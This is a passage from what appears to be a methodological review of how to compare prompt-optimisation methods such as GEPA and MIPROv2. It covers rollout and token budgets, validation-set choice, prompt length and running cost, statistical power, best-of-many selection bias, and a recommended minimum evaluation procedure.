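| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
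| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The simple search matched GEPA's average with fewer than half as many rollouts, and it cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, it came within half a point of GEPA. GEPA still beat MIPROv2 in these runs, but by less than in the original paper, with a lead of 4.3 points instead of 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini and 4.9 instead of 7.0 with Qwen3 8B.

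The tie depends on Chen's choice of budget for HoVer. The simple search first ran on HoVer with 620 rollouts and scored 45.7 per cent. Chen judged this budget too small and reported a run with 7,068 rollouts instead. With the first result, the simple search would have averaged 59.6 per cent, 1.5 points behind GEPA rather than tied with it. That would still be a strong result for such a simple method, since it would have used about a sixth of GEPA's rollouts.

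Chen did not always use the larger budget when it improved a score. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, the simple search rose from 59.0 to 63.7 per cent when given 6,120 rollouts, but the main results kept the lower score. Chen presents the figures as trade-offs between cost and performance, not as a ranking. Setting the budgets before the first run, or showing each method's score at several budgets, would make a ranking possible.

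The comparison also depends on how the results are summarised. The simple search and GEPA tie on average accuracy, but the simple search removes a larger average share of the unoptimised prompt's errors, 26.2 per cent against 24.2. By this measure, a one-point gain counts for more when the unoptimised prompt already scores highly. On PUPA, the simple search leads GEPA by only four points, but it removed 69 per cent of the errors and GEPA removed 48.

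*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) also found that its simple optimiser, an agent called ReAPO, was competitive with GEPA on public benchmarks while using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts. On a business task that involved answering questions about products, ReAPO raised the score by 8.9 points and GEPA lowered it by 10.4.

### Training and validation items

The choice of validation items can affect the result more than the choice of optimiser. Chen ran the simple search on AIME with Qwen3 8B and tried three ways of choosing the validation items from 45 older problems.

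| Validation items | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| The first 15 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| A random 15 | 66.7 | 55.3 |
| All 45 | 55.6 | 53.3 |

The prompt produced using the first 15 validation items scored slightly below the unoptimised prompt's 47.3 per cent, while the one produced using 15 random items scored 8 points above it. These are single runs, but the 9-point gap between them is larger than GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 in either paper. Every method in a comparison should therefore use the same validation items, and a random sample is safer than the start of a file, where similar items may be grouped together.

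A larger search also makes it more likely that the winning prompt fits the validation items by chance. When Chen tripled the search budget on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell.

The largest gap between validation and test scores was on IFBench, where the winning prompt with GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7 per cent on the validation items and 51.5 per cent on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to small validation sets with scores near the maximum. But in Agrawal and colleagues' IFBench setup, the training and validation items come from a different dataset than the test items, which include new kinds of instruction. Harder or unfamiliar test items therefore probably explain part of the gap.

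A simple safeguard is to keep the starting prompt unless the new one beats it on the validation items. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which several language-model agents work together, applies this rule to both of its optimisers. Performance on one set of test items still fell by 16 points, so the rule's reliability depends on how well the validation items predict test results.

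Labelled examples can also be scarce. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave three methods the same 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples per dataset. The few-shot prompt included all of them, a retrieval method chose the five most similar to each question, and an optimiser used half for training and half for validation. This comparison tests how best to use a few hundred labelled examples, which a comparison with equal rollouts can't do.

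### The model that writes the prompts and the model that uses them

Most optimisers need a language model to write new prompts, and a stronger prompt-writing model may help one method more than another. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA entirely with Qwen3 8B, then tested the resulting prompts on GPT-4.1 mini. Those prompts averaged 62.0 per cent, 3.2 points below the prompts GEPA produced with GPT-4.1 mini itself but above MIPROv2's 58.7.

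*ROMA* (2026) presents GEPA+, a version of GEPA that collects proposals from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then uses other model calls to judge and merge them. It scored 65.0 per cent on HotpotQA, against 62.0 for GEPA. This comparison can't separate the benefit of the new procedure from the benefit of using three models to generate proposals. Running ordinary GEPA with each of the three models in turn generating the proposals would help to separate them.

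In their chess benchmark, Lesort and colleagues used the same writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for every method that needed one. It solved 55.4 per cent of the puzzles, far more than any model under test. Four of the six optimisers could therefore draw on guidance from a much stronger chess model, while the other two only add worked examples from the tested model's own correct answers. Sharing one writer treats the methods equally in one sense, but it gives an advantage to those that use a writer.

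The choice of models also affects the comparison. SIMBA, an optimiser that compares successful and failed attempts, had the largest average gain in the chess study, mainly because of one model. The table shows the average gain in percentage points across the models on which both SIMBA and GEPA could run.

| Models included | SIMBA | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Without Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.3 | 0.7 |

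An evaluator who left out Flash Lite would rank GEPA first, and one who tested only Flash Lite would find SIMBA better by almost 7 points. A study that uses a single model can't show whether its ranking would hold for other models.

### Prompt length and running cost

Evaluators pay once to search for a prompt, but users pay for its length every time they run it. Chen measured the length of the prompts for GPT-4.1 mini in tokens, adding all the prompts together in systems with several steps.

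| Benchmark | Simple search | GEPA | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 591 | 2,105 | 2,521 |
| HoVer | 460 | 2,309 | 2,922 |
| IFBench | 259 | 1,254 | 1,893 |
| PUPA | 270 | 1,180 | 1,978 |
| AIME-2025 | 227 | 1,330 | 748 |
| LiveBench-Math | 337 | 984 | 950 |

On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts are 1,514 tokens longer than those from the simple search. At about $0.40 per million input tokens, the price implied by Chen's cost figures, the extra length would cost about $61 for every 100,000 questions. That is more than five times the average cost of running GEPA on a benchmark. GEPA's prompts also scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, which may justify the cost, but on PUPA they were longer and scored lower.

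Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA's prompts are cheap to run because they are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several worked examples. In Chen's runs, GEPA's prompts were at most 1.7 times shorter, and on the two mathematics benchmarks they were longer. Prompt length varies between runs and tasks, so evaluators should measure it in each study.

The *Reinforced Agent* result looks less impressive when prompt length is taken into account. The gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points came with a GEPA prompt of 1,599 tokens, about 4.5 times as long as the 358-token hand-written one.

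Retrieval looks better on the same basis. In the study by Krazius and colleagues, retrieval prompts with five examples reached a best average accuracy of 78.3 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for the best few-shot prompts, which contained 200 examples. However, retrieval also needs a search system, which takes resources of its own.

A prompt affects running costs through both its own length and the length of the replies. Lesort and colleagues found that optimisation made seven of their eight chess models more expensive to run. The exception was Muse Spark, and they suspect the new prompt made its long reasoning more efficient. Reporting input and output tokens per question would cover both effects.

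### What the shared test beds hold constant

Several projects try to solve these problems by testing methods in a common setup. They control different things.

The library by Zehle and colleagues puts four optimisers behind one interface and can stop each at the same number of tokens. Their comparison allowed one million tokens per run, which cost less than $0.15. CAPO, an optimiser developed by some of the same researchers, scored highest on both datasets, with 93.7 per cent on GSM8K and 56.3 on SST-5. OPRO came second on SST-5 but last on GSM8K, where it scored 69.7 per cent, below the unoptimised prompts' average of 78.1.

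A token limit tracks cost more closely than a rollout limit, because long prompts and replies use up the budget faster. But a million tokens is a small budget for GEPA. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it allows fewer than 1,000 rollouts, while the GEPA paper's runs averaged 3,936. The ranking could change with a larger budget.

MAS-PromptBench keeps the base model fixed and varies the task, how the agents work together, their message format and the team size. The results on its project page are for GEPA, which raised a single agent's score by an average of 4.2 points across nine tasks. For four kinds of multi-agent team, the average change ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points. Teams of two gained 2.4 points on average, and teams of ten lost 2.1.

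GEPA's largest gain also shows why the starting score matters. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GEPA raised the score of a chain of agents in one existing framework from 60 to 84 per cent. A second version of the chain started at 84 per cent and fell to 80 after optimisation, so GEPA may have repaired a weakness in the first version that the second didn't have. All the BFCL scores are multiples of 4, which suggests that the test used only 25 items, so a gain of 24 points would be six items.

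The chess benchmark includes 141 optimisation runs across eight models. Lesort and colleagues gave every model the same one-sentence starting instruction but left each optimiser on its recommended settings. This shows what a user would get without changing those settings, but it doesn't equalise the optimisers' budgets. The best optimiser varied by model, but GEPA had the highest median gain and raised the average score of six of the eight models. When three of the models played short games against a chess engine, the prompts that did better on puzzles didn't significantly improve average move quality.

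Krazius and colleagues used GPT-4o mini on six datasets with 200 test items each. Their optimiser averaged between 74.0 and 74.3 per cent, slightly below the 74.5 of the zero-shot prompt it started from. They found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any dataset where they could test it. However, the optimiser ran for only three rounds and had to preserve the output format. On the arithmetic dataset, the starting prompt asked only for the chosen option, so the optimiser probably couldn't add a request to reason first, which might have been the most useful change.

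*When Punctuation Matters* (2025) tests five methods for making models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, on eight models and 52 tasks. A method can reduce sensitivity without raising the average score, so the results of these methods don't belong in the same ranking as an optimiser's.

The table summarises the comparisons of accuracy.

| Study | Tasks | Task models | Budget or data held equal | Metric |
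|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Six: questions, retrieval, instructions, privacy, mathematics | GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 8B | Rollouts, 1,839 to 7,051 per task | Each task's own score |
| Chen, GEPA comparison | The same six | The same two | Rollouts equal for GEPA and MIPROv2 only | Each task's own score, cost |
| Zehle and colleagues | GSM8K, SST-5 | Gemma 3 27B | One million tokens | Accuracy |
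| *MAS-PromptBench* | Nine: reasoning, coding, tool use | One base model per comparison | The system's design, apart from the factor under test | Accuracy, exact match, share of code tasks solved |
| Lesort and colleagues | Chess puzzles | Eight | Starting instruction and prompt-writing model, but not budget | Share of puzzles solved, quality of moves |
| Krazius and colleagues | Six: arithmetic, logic, common sense, facts | GPT-4o mini | 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples | Accuracy |

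These studies cannot be combined into one ranking of methods. The two most similar papers, Agrawal and colleagues' and Chen's, use the same benchmarks, models and GEPA budgets, but their scores on AIME-2025 are far apart.

| Model and study | Unoptimised | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Chen | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues | 27.3 | 32.0 |
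| Qwen3 8B, Chen | 47.3 | 59.3 |

In Chen's runs, Qwen3 8B scored 15 points higher without optimisation than it did with GEPA in the original paper. The two studies even rank the models differently on AIME. *ROMA* reports a third figure for GPT-4.1 mini with GEPA, 30.0 per cent. Some unreported difference in the setup, such as the limit on reply length, must have affected the scores more than the optimiser did.

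Only the differences between methods within each paper can be compared across the two. In both papers, GEPA beat MIPROv2 on average with both models, and this result is more reliable than either paper's estimate of the margin. The chess study can be compared more loosely with the one by Krazius and colleagues, since optimisation did little for GPT-4o mini in both. They used different optimisers and tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence about that model than about any method.

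## Checking whether a prompt method's gain is real

Even when two prompt methods get the same data and budget, one will usually score higher by chance. The error has four main sources: the test has a limited number of items, the model may answer the same item differently on another run, an optimiser may return a different prompt each time, and the evaluator may report the best of many prompts. These need different remedies. For example, collecting 100 answers to each item can't make up for having only 30 items.

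### How many items a small gain needs

Both prompts should be tested on the same items, so that neither gets a harder set. The difference in their scores then depends on the items that only one prompt gets right. If the new prompt alone is right on 6 per cent of all items and the old prompt alone on 4 per cent, the new prompt scores 2 percentage points higher.

An evaluator might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain (the test's power) and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the prompts are equally good. If $q$ is the share of items on which the prompts disagree and $d$ is the gain, the number of items needed is about

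$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.10-0.0004)}{0.0004}\approx 1{,}950$$

Testing the prompts on separate sets of items would take about 8,100 items for each, assuming they score 70 and 72 per cent.

Many prompt studies use 200 items or fewer. If two prompts give different results on about 10 per cent of 200 items, a gain has to be about 6 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 50 items, the results would differ on only about five. Even if the new prompt did better on all five, two equally good prompts would produce a 5–0 split in either direction about 6 per cent of the time.

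Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 200 items, an observed gain must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant gain will be more than twice the true gain.

### Asking the same question many times

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how consistently models answer. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, with the temperature at zero. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right in most attempts on about 47 per cent of the questions, in at least 90 attempts on 36 per cent, and in all 100 on 30 per cent.

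They point out that 30 per cent isn't significantly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so GPT-4o did much better than this comparison suggests.

The apparent benefit of a prompt can depend on the pass mark. Without the instruction about answer format, GPT-4o mini scored 12 points lower when a question counted as correct only if all 100 replies were right. When a simple majority was enough, it scored 1.5 points higher without the instruction, which wasn't a significant difference. The instruction apparently made the model more consistent without increasing the number of questions it usually got right. Evaluators should therefore choose a pass mark that suits the intended use before they see the results.

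Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. Over all the questions, the two wordings never differed by more than 4 points, and the difference wasn't significant. The differences on single questions are too large to be chance, because with 100 attempts per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most 7 points, and the largest of 198 chance differences would be about 19 points.

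A follow-up with 25 attempts per question, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), provides weaker evidence. It tested threats and offers of tips on five models and found little overall effect, but it reports improvements of up to 36 points on individual GPQA questions. Noise might explain much of these improvements, because the standard error of a difference between two prompts can reach 14 points with so few attempts, and the largest of 198 chance differences could be close to 39 points.

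In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used the same design to test personas and found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy. Oddly, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be a young child raised its GPQA score by 9.8 points ($p=0.005$). A result that strong occurs by chance about once in 200 comparisons, and the study made dozens. Basil and colleagues reasonably treat it as a quirk of one model. Testing that persona again on new questions would show whether the effect is real.

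Repeated replies reduce only one part of the error. With $N$ items and $r$ replies to each item per prompt, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{items}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{replies}}^2}{r}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the true gain differs between items, and $\sigma_{\text{replies}}$ measures the randomness of single replies. If they are 20 and 60 points and there are 198 items, the standard error is 4.5 points with one reply per item, 1.7 with 25 and 1.5 with 100. Beyond 25 replies per item, adding items would reduce the error much more than adding replies.

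### The best of many prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests 36 prompts on 500 items, and all of them have a true accuracy of 70 per cent. Each measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/500}$, or 2.05 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 36 scores will on average be 2.12 standard errors too high. The top-scoring prompt will therefore appear to beat an equally good starting prompt by about 4.3 points on average.

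| Prompts tested | Standard errors above the truth | False gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 2.12 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 |

Taking the highest of five test scores, as Aali and colleagues apparently did in the DSPy and HELM study, noticeably biases the result upward. Testing the highest-scoring prompt again on new items removes this bias.

In practice the errors are correlated, because an unusually easy set of items raises every prompt's score. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the false gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the false gain from 4.3 points to about 2.2.

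Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimate the false gain from the test results, so they don't have to guess the correlation. They studied whether optimisers help the group of items on which a model does worst. In CivilComments, for example, the model judges whether online comments are toxic, and each group contains the comments that mention one of eight identities, such as a religion or race. They averaged each group's accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments (balanced accuracy) and took the lowest average as the prompt's score.

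The pool for CivilComments contained 25 prompts from optimisers and 11 one-line edits of the starting prompt that changed only how strict it was. Gemma 3 12B answered with all of them. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the existing items, with replacement, and use it for every prompt. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on the new set, then subtract the gain it had on the real test. This leaves only noise.
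3. Record the largest of the remaining gains.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. The average of the recorded values is the gain to expect from chance, and the share that are at least as large as the observed gain is the $p$-value.

They also applied it to two other datasets. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are ten genres. The third dataset contains toxic comments in six languages.

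| Worst-group score | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain, points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Expected by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Exceeded by chance 5 per cent of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| $p$-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would on average. Most of the prompts significantly shifted the balance between missed toxic comments and false alarms, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test.

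Reporting only the worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. One of GEPA's prompts raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by a significant 6.1 points. German slipped slightly and became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Reporting the gain for the group that started out worst avoids this problem.

The number of groups also affects whether gains are significant. Marchenko and Somov split the same MultiNLI items into random groups and compared the 22 optimised prompts again. Seventeen prompts had significant gains when the whole test was one group, but none did with ten groups, because each group's score was less precise.

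On Gemma, four prompts significantly improved results for the group that started out worst, two on MultiNLI and two on multilingual toxicity. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains held on either model. Two of the prompts did significantly worse than the starting prompt on at least one model. If the original gains had been luck, they would have shrunk towards zero rather than become significant losses, so they were probably real but specific to Gemma.

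### When optimisation is worthwhile

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisation methods on four tasks, running each combination three times. Each method could try about 100 prompts using 20 training questions, and its final prompt was scored on 100 test questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49 per cent of the 72 runs scored below the zero-shot prompt.

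| Task | Zero-shot score | Average after optimisation | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The comparison with a coin flip combines different results for HelpSteer2 and the other three tasks. On HelpSteer2, all six methods had a higher average score than the zero-shot prompt. If every individual HelpSteer2 run also beat that prompt, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other tasks, or 65 per cent, scored below it. Counting wins and losses also ignores their size. The average change over all four tasks was a gain of 0.9 points, almost entirely because of HelpSteer2.

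HelpSteer2 requires an assessment against a rubric, written in a structured data format called JSON. Haiku can write JSON but answers in ordinary prose unless the prompt asks for it. The other three tasks accept ordinary prose, so an optimiser had less to fix. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a model can produce a useful format but doesn't do so by default. This explanation is plausible but rests on one successful task. Someone who knew the scoring rules could also have asked for JSON in the starting prompt.

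They propose a headroom test to find such tasks. The evaluator writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts and scores them and the zero-shot prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate beats the zero-shot prompt by more than 2 points, optimisation is worthwhile. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

The test's main weakness is that it uses the best of many prompts. When answers are marked right or wrong, one extra correct answer out of 20 adds 5 points, so a single lucky answer can be enough to pass. Graded scores usually vary less, but the best of 20 candidates will still tend to look better than it is. The evidence for the 2-point threshold also comes only from the same four tasks. It would be safer to choose the best candidate on one set of questions and compare it with the zero-shot prompt on another.

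The test result applies only to the model tested. On Feedback-Bench, four of the six methods beat the zero-shot prompt with Amazon Nova Lite, but only one did with Haiku. On HelpSteer2, only one method beat the zero-shot prompt with Nova Lite.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their system searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Each report is scored from 0 to 1 on whether its answer is right and whether the citations support it. They optimised the system's two prompts with GEPA, using 24 training and 24 validation tasks, then tested the optimised prompts on 500 tasks about entirely different topics.

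| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

All three runs produced a clear gain, with a mean of 0.107. But the gain looked larger on the validation tasks than it was, by a factor of about 2.6 in the first run. The third run also ranked below the first on the validation tasks but above it on the held-out tasks.

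Lumer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to selecting a prompt on a few noisily scored tasks, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the first run's winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, yet the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about as much as on new topics.

Lumer and colleagues then removed the memorised answers from the optimised prompt and kept the general rules, such as using one citation per claim and checking that the page supports it. On 100 held-out tasks, this shorter prompt gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full one. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the 0.036 difference between the two prompts was significant. They call the shorter version hand-written, but they took its rules from the optimised prompt, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of them without the search.

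Both studies used small training sets, so a lack of data alone can't explain why their results differ. The research system had specific habits to correct, much as Haiku had to learn to use JSON on HelpSteer2. GEPA also received separate comments on each aspect of the citations. When a single overall score replaced those comments in a smaller experiment, the average held-out result fell from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, though each figure comes from only two runs.

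### What predicts a gain

An optimiser can improve a prompt only if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, express this by splitting the variance of the measured scores into two parts. For one question, with $N$ prompts that succeed with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and $M$ replies per prompt, the expected variance is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[p(1-p)\big]}{M}\;+\;\operatorname{mean}\big[(p-\bar p)^2\big]$$

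Both means are taken over the prompts, and $\bar p$ is their average probability of success. The first term comes from the randomness of the replies and the second from real differences between the prompts.

If one prompt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the real difference between them contributes 0.01 to the variance in their scores. With one reply per prompt, randomness in the replies contributes 0.115, so the better prompt will often lose. With 16 replies per prompt, the random part falls to 0.007, which is less than the real difference contributes.

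Adding training questions also reduces the noise, but it can reduce the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one question and 40 per cent on another, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 percentage points on each question, but both average 60 per cent over the two.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern in AIME's mathematics problems, where different prompts work better for different questions. In IFBench's instruction-following tasks, a good prompt tends to help with most questions. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a prompt writer, either on all the training questions or on a few that separated the prompts well. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, in per cent.

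| | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, all questions | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, best selected subset | 54.0 (2 questions) | 37.4 (16 questions) |

The 54.0 per cent comes from the best of five subsets, and the other four scored between 45.0 and 50.1 per cent. The prompts from the best subset also did better on three other mathematics competitions, so their gain looks real, but a typical subset would give a smaller gain. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best subset gained only 1.4 points on AIME 2025. The gains also carried over to a larger Qwen3 model, whereas those Marchenko and Somov tested on models from other developers did not.

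An evaluator can run the same calculation before starting a search, by collecting several replies to each of a dozen or so varied prompts. If the real differences between prompts are tiny compared with the noise, an optimiser will need many more replies or more informative questions. Unlike the headroom test, which looks only at the best prompt, this calculation uses the results from all of them.

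The kind of edit may matter as well. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser, adjusting for differences such as the length of the earlier prompt. Four associations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests:

- On tasks that require a sequence of steps, adding redundant or irrelevant material went with a loss of 6.0 points.
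- On the same tasks, asking the model to monitor its own reasoning went with a gain of 6.2 points.
- In mathematics, adding general reminders such as "make sure to" went with a loss of 10.3 points.
- In logic, asking for a brief or simple answer went with a loss of 8.3 points.

These figures don't prove that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser often makes several edits at once, and it may add reminders when a prompt is scoring poorly. The mathematics result also depends heavily on one dataset. Before adjustment, reminders were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on MultiArith but only 1.9 on GSM8K. Someone reviewing an optimised prompt could use the list to decide which additions to remove and test separately.

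Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, shows that optimising a prompt on a small dataset can make it much worse. Singh gave the optimiser GEPA 30 training items from a set of hard arithmetic problems and tested each final prompt on 50 items. The starting prompt scored 62.4 per cent, while GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0 per cent over five runs. Two fixed prompts scored 68.0 and 70.0 per cent. Singh therefore recommends testing strong fixed prompts before trying an optimiser on so little data.

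However, the size of GEPA's fall is doubtful. The starting prompt scored 33.3 per cent on the training items, far below its 62.4 per cent on the test. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or scoring. Some training scores are 41.7 per cent, which is impossible with 30 items marked right or wrong, and Singh notes that they need checking.

The study also shows why evaluators should repeat the search. MAGE, Singh's own optimiser, averaged 46.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, but its best run reached 60.0. Reporting only that run would have overstated the average by almost 14 points. Singh recommends at least five runs. With this much variation, the difference between two methods' averages over five runs each has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Five runs are therefore enough to support MAGE's 12-point lead over GEPA on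 these items, but would not be enough to support a 5-point lead.

### A minimum procedure

An evaluator who wants to claim that one prompt method beats another should do at least the following:

1. Before testing, choose the score, the smallest gain that would matter and the number of test items needed to detect it. A small pilot can show how often the methods disagree.
2. Give both methods the same model, data and budget, and include a good fixed prompt as a baseline.
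3. Run each optimiser at least five times from the beginning. For a hand-written method, write several prompts.
4. Choose each run's final prompt using validation items alone, and record how many prompts the search tried.
5. Test all the final prompts on the same new items, from different topics or documents if the claim is meant to cover them. If replies vary between runs, collect several per item.
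6. Report the average difference over all the runs, with a confidence interval that allows for variation between both items and runs. If several items come from one document, resample whole documents when calculating it.
7. If the test items helped to pick the winner, score it again on new items. If there are none left, compare its gain with the one expected by chance from that number of prompts.
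8. Limit the claim to the models and tasks in the test, or repeat the comparison on others.

The final test needn't cost much. Testing five prompts from each of two methods on 1,950 items takes 19,500 calls. At the prices Lesort and colleagues paid for chess puzzles, that would cost about $1.40 with GPT-4o Mini and $37 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Finding 1,950 items with reliable reference answers is usually harder than paying for the calls. An evaluator with only 200 items can still publish the difference and its confidence interval, but shouldn't claim a winner if the interval includes zero.
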